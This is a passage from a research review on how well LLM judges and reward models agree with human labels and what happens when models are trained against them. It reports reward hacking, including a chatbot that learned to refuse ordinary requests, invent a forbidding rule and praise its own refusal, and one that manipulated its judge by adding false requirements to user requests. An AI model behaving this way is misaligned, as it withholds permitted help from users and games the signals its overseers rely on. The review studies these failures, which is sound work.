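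Scores on the human part of PPE have risen fairly slowly. The best score was 68.6% in Frick and colleagues' 2024 results and 70.6% in the comparison Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. The 70.6% came from a scalar reward model that also scored 82.6% on RM-Bench. Scores may be approaching the ceiling, but most of the models in the 2026 comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest current judges may do better.

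### Scoring higher than the annotators

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants, a judge matched human pass-or-fail labels 82.6% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 79.3% of the time. *MSI-Bench* concludes that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the annotators could read the judge's evidence before labeling, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge.

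Even without that influence, a judge can get such a result without having better judgment than a person. If people split 80/20 on every pair, two of them agree 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with one of them 80% of the time. This judge has learned what most people choose, which is useful, but it doesn't detect anything that people miss.

Sharing the annotators' mistakes can raise a judge's score in the same way. Suppose 80% of annotators overlook a wrong unit in an answer about a medicine and prefer that answer for its clear layout. A judge that also overlooks the error will match 80% of the labels, while one that catches it will match 20%. On pairs like this, a judge reaches the noise ceiling by making the same mistake as most annotators.

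A judge can also predict correctly which option most people prefer but be far wrong about the size of that majority. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories written by a reasoning model and another model. A panel of five judge configurations preferred the reasoning model's stories in 98.3% of the pairs where it had a preference, while people preferred them 58.0% of the time. Comparing only which model each group favored would show perfect agreement. Three of the five configurations use the same Llama model, so the panel doesn't provide five independent opinions.

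A judge's test scores would be easier to interpret if reported separately for clear and contested items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. On those, a judge that gave yes-or-no ratings was right 93% of the time. Its accuracy on the rest depended heavily on how much the annotators agreed.

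### Training a model against the judge

A harder test of a judge is to train another model with it and evaluate that model's answers. Training pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards, including answers unlike any in the judge's test set. If the model learns to exploit a weakness in the judge, its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse by some other measure. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

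Frick and colleagues ran this kind of test with people as the final evaluators. They trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preferences chosen by a different scalar reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. The original model was rated 1178. The trained copies ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four of them were rated slightly below the original.

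A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings better than its accuracy on answers known to be right or wrong. Noisy labels can therefore still identify which reward model will produce a chatbot that people like. The human votes may have predicted the ratings well partly because both came from voters on the same platform, so any habit those voters share would affect both. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on right-or-wrong answers predicted them no worse than before. The comparison also included only nine reward models.

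### Over-optimization without human noise

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, removed human disagreement from the labels by having one fixed model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9. The researchers treated these scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then by GRPO, with a reward that fell with the square of the error. The researchers then trained three chatbots against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

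The judges' agreement with the large model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was a poor guide to what happened next:

| Judge | Agreement with the large model | Did the large model also come to score the chatbots highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.897 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 0.859 | Yes |
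| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 0.893 | Yes |

Chatbots trained against the judges that didn't reason eventually received nearly the maximum reward from their own judge, while their scores from the large model rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Training against the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the large model's reasoning didn't lead to a collapse, even though that judge's agreement was among the lowest in the table.

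But the large model also gave high scores to bad answers. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama chatbot trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the chatbot had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The large model gave these refusals high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a different model compares the answers, the chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of several much stronger models. In a smaller experiment with a judge trained by label matching on pairs, the chatbot also learned to manipulate the judge by adding false requirements to the user's request.

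Over-optimization can therefore occur without human label noise. The labels came from one model with its randomness turned off, so annotators' moods and differences of taste played no part. Cleaner labels alone won't make a judge safe to train against. The researchers never varied the noise, so the study doesn't show whether noisy labels make the problem worse. It shows that a fixed standard can be consistent and still wrong about unusual answers, which is also a risk for developers who replace human labels with a model's.

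### Judges trained on story votes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges on labels that came only indirectly from human choices. They used LitBench, a set of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, and counted the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. A 32-billion-parameter model, which they call Gold, learned from 21,000 of these pairs and then matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 others. They used Gold to relabel about 21,800 further pairs and trained the smaller judges on those labels.

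Some of the smaller judges learned by imitation to name a winner immediately. Others reasoned first and were trained through GRPO with a reward for matching the label. The researchers doubled the reward for a correct verdict when the judge's majority verdict was right in both answer orders, but they note that GRPO's standardization cancels almost all of this bonus.

GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with Gold from 60.0% to 83.2%. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the other judges. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models. At each step, a writing model produced two new stories, the judge picked one, and the model learned from the choice. Gold compared the resulting models, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

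The judges with lower test scores usually trained better writing models. In seven of eight comparisons, the writing model trained against a judge without reasoning had the higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points. In one run, a writing model trained against a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a writing model trained against the original model, before judge training, was at 542. Stopping the judge's own training earlier could also help. A version that agreed with Gold 79.2% of the time trained a better writing model than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

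The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the judges also learned by different methods. It also relies on Gold, which doesn't reason before answering and may share preferences with other judges that don't. A larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the writers trained without a reasoning judge in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of such a writer began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

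The human votes affect these results only through Gold. Upvotes can reflect when a story was posted and how many people saw it, as well as its quality, although LitBench filters pairs to reduce this. Gold's 21% disagreement with the votes could come from noise in the votes, Gold's own mistakes or both. Relabeling the stories replaced many voters' choices with one model's verdicts, so the smaller judges learned from more uniform labels than people would have given them.

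The judges' test scores therefore measure agreement with Gold, not how well the judges predict people's votes. If a judge agrees with Gold on 83% of the 1,000 test pairs and Gold agrees with the votes on 79%, the judge could agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% to 96% of the pairs. If the judge's disagreements with Gold are unrelated to Gold's disagreements with the votes, the figure is about 69%.

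To measure what human label noise does at this stage, researchers could train one judge on the original votes and another on Gold's labels for the same stories. They could then train a writer against each judge and ask people which writer's stories they prefer.
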